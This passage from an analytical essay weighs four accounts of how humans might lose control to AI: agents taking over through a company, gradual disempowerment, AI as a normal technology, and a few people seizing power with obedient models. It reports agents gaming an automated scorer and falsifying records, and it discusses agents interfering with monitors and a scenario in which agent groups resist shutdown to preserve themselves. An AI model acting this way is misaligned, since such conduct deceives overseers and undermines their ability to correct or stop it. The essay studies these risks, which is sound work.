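The main goal of OpenAI's July agents was to fool an automated scorer. They didn't try to influence OpenAI's next model or gain control of the company, and political power is of little use to an agent whose only goal is to pass a test. On this view, the attack was a serious security failure but is little evidence about takeover.

Cotra accepts that the agents were pursuing a score, but she worries about what they did to get it, which included days of joint research and attempts to falsify records. She thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The same skills would be useful to agents with more ambitious aims.

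METR's assessment suggested that wanting to finish a hard task could be enough for the first step. The same motive might also lead an agent to interfere with a monitor that keeps interrupting it. But the third and fourth steps require agents to care what future models do after their own tasks have ended, or at least to behave as if they cared. This part of Cotra's chain has the least support from current evidence, since METR found no agent with a long-term plan to gain power outside artificial scenarios.

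*AI 2027* offers one way to fill the gap. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself because doing so helps its members get everything else they want. Human organisations often outlive their founders for similar reasons. Some of the July agents also put their own tasks at risk to benefit others, and their projects continued after individual agents had stopped running. But those agents shared a problem that would have disappeared when the evaluation ended. A lasting group would need an aim that lasted from one task to the next, and training would have to produce that aim.

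Training might give agents a strong attachment to their group, since companies want agents that can work together for weeks on large research projects. It might also leave them no more attached to their group than employees are to a temporary committee. Turner's argument that training mainly strengthens rewarded habits is compatible with either outcome.

### Other ways people might lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI system planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do most of what those people do, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies, for instance, can more easily ignore its citizens. Competition puts any company or country that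 holds back at a disadvantage.

On this account, people could lose their influence even if a company solved the alignment problem completely, so an inspection that found no problems at OpenAI or Anthropic would not rule out that loss. Early on, people could plausibly see this happening and vote to stop it, but that gets harder if their bargaining power declines before most of them feel any harm.

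Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much less dramatic future. They compare AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies, whose effects took decades because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI, and favour policies that help society withstand failures over policies aimed at preventing superintelligence. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

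AI companies have changed much faster, as the rapid spread of Codex within OpenAI shows. The normal-technology account therefore describes AI companies poorly, and most of Cotra's chain of events takes place inside them. The account is much stronger as a reason to doubt that governments will soon hand control of their armies to AI.

Finally, people could seize power using AI that does exactly what they tell it, a possibility Apollo also raised. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines a company so far ahead that the police and the military depend on its AI, which secretly follows the chief executive's orders. Or the company might keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons. As in Cotra's main argument, the decisive stage would happen inside the company, but better alignment could make the danger worse.

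Cotra is considering two legal remedies. One would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so that no company has a secret advantage. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. Both would need outside verification. Requiring companies to sell access could also make dangerous abilities available sooner, so it would depend on good safeguards against misuse.

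The four accounts make different predictions:

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over through a company | A hidden group of agents that lasts beyond single tasks and passes its aims to later models | Thorough outside searches that keep finding no such group as agents take over more research |
| People gradually lose influence | People lose control even where each AI system does what its owner wants | Governments that stay responsive to citizens after AI does most paid work |
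| AI is a normal technology | Wider effects take decades, even while abilities improve quickly | Governments that give AI critical decisions within a few years, without a long record of reliability |
| A few people seize power | Obedient models that secretly serve their controllers against the law | Verified controls that prevent anyone from secretly retraining or instructing the best models |

Cotra's forecast about the first step is the easiest to put a date on, but it may be hard to check. If nobody reports a lasting rogue deployment by the end of February 2027, agents may have been unable to create one, may not have tried, or may have succeeded without anyone finding out. Only searches by people with wide access to the companies' systems could do much to tell which happened, and no outside group has yet had that access at every leading company.
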